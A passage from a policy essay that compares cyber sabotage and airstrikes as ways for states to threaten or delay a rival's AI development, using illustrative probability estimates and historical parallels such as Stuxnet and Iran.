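| Willingness to carry it out | Fairly high | Very low between nuclear powers at peace |

### Three separate questions

A leader would almost certainly order sabotage more readily than an airstrike. Governments already break into one another's networks in peacetime, and a leader who orders sabotage can hope that nobody finds out. The wargames give this only mixed support, since some players hacked eagerly while others held back for fear of escalation. But no nuclear power has bombed another's data centers in peacetime, and it is hard to imagine one doing so except in desperation.

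It is less clear which threat a rival would believe, because the rival must believe that the attacker is both willing and able to act. A rival would mostly doubt the attacker's ability to carry out sabotage, which the attacker cannot easily prove without putting that ability at risk. Drones have already been seen to disable a data center, so the doubt about airstrikes is mostly whether the attacker is willing to launch them, and showing more missiles would not remove it.

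Airstrikes would probably cause a longer delay than sabotage. The evidence is decent for buildings and equipment but poor for AI projects. But hidden corruption that lasted for weeks could set a training run back further than an airstrike would if the developer had a second cluster.

An example with invented numbers shows why the three answers should stay separate. Suppose a government thinks its rival is 80 percent likely to try sabotage, which would work 30 percent of the time, and 10 percent likely to try an airstrike, which would work 90 percent of the time. The chance of successful sabotage is 24 percent, and the chance of a successful airstrike is 9 percent. If successful sabotage would delay the project by 27 days and a successful airstrike by 180, the expected delay is about 6 days from sabotage and 16 from an airstrike. The airstrike would then be the greater worry, even though the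 government thinks it less likely, unless it put the chance of an attempt below 4 percent.

A figure below 4 percent seems reasonable for the United States and China in peacetime, but it would be far too low for Iran or its neighbours in the Gulf. Whether sabotage is the better threat may therefore depend more on whether bombing is a realistic possibility between the two countries than on how good the hackers are.

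### Sabotage first, with airstrikes in reserve

A state could use both, starting with sabotage and threatening to bomb the data center if that failed, which is roughly how the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* works. In the example above, a 9 percent chance of a successful airstrike after failed sabotage would raise the overall chance of a successful attack from 24 to 31 percent. If the rival put the chance of an airstrike after failed sabotage at 30 percent instead of 10, the overall chance would be 45 percent. Keeping airstrikes in reserve helps a lot only if the rival believes the attacker would use them.

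The threat of bombing does not make the hackers more capable, so it cannot remove the rival's main doubt about sabotage, though it could make the rival less eager to retaliate after discovering an attack. MIRI thinks smaller attacks might gradually convince the rival that the attacker is serious enough to bomb. That seems possible if the rival notices the attacks, but the rival might instead see them as a sign of weakness, for the reasons O'Rourke gives.

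Starting with sabotage also warns the rival. Once a developer knows it is under attack, it can copy the model weights to other sites, as Yandex moved its supercomputers after the first strikes. A later airstrike might then destroy the chips but not the model. Bombing first would preserve surprise, but with a much greater risk of war.

Iran faced both kinds of attack, Stuxnet first and airstrikes more than a decade later. In between, it expanded its enrichment plants, then accepted limits in the 2015 nuclear deal in return for relief from heavy sanctions. How much the threat of bombing contributed to that decision is unclear. Sabotage does not seem to have persuaded Iran to stop enriching, even when backed by a credible threat of airstrikes.
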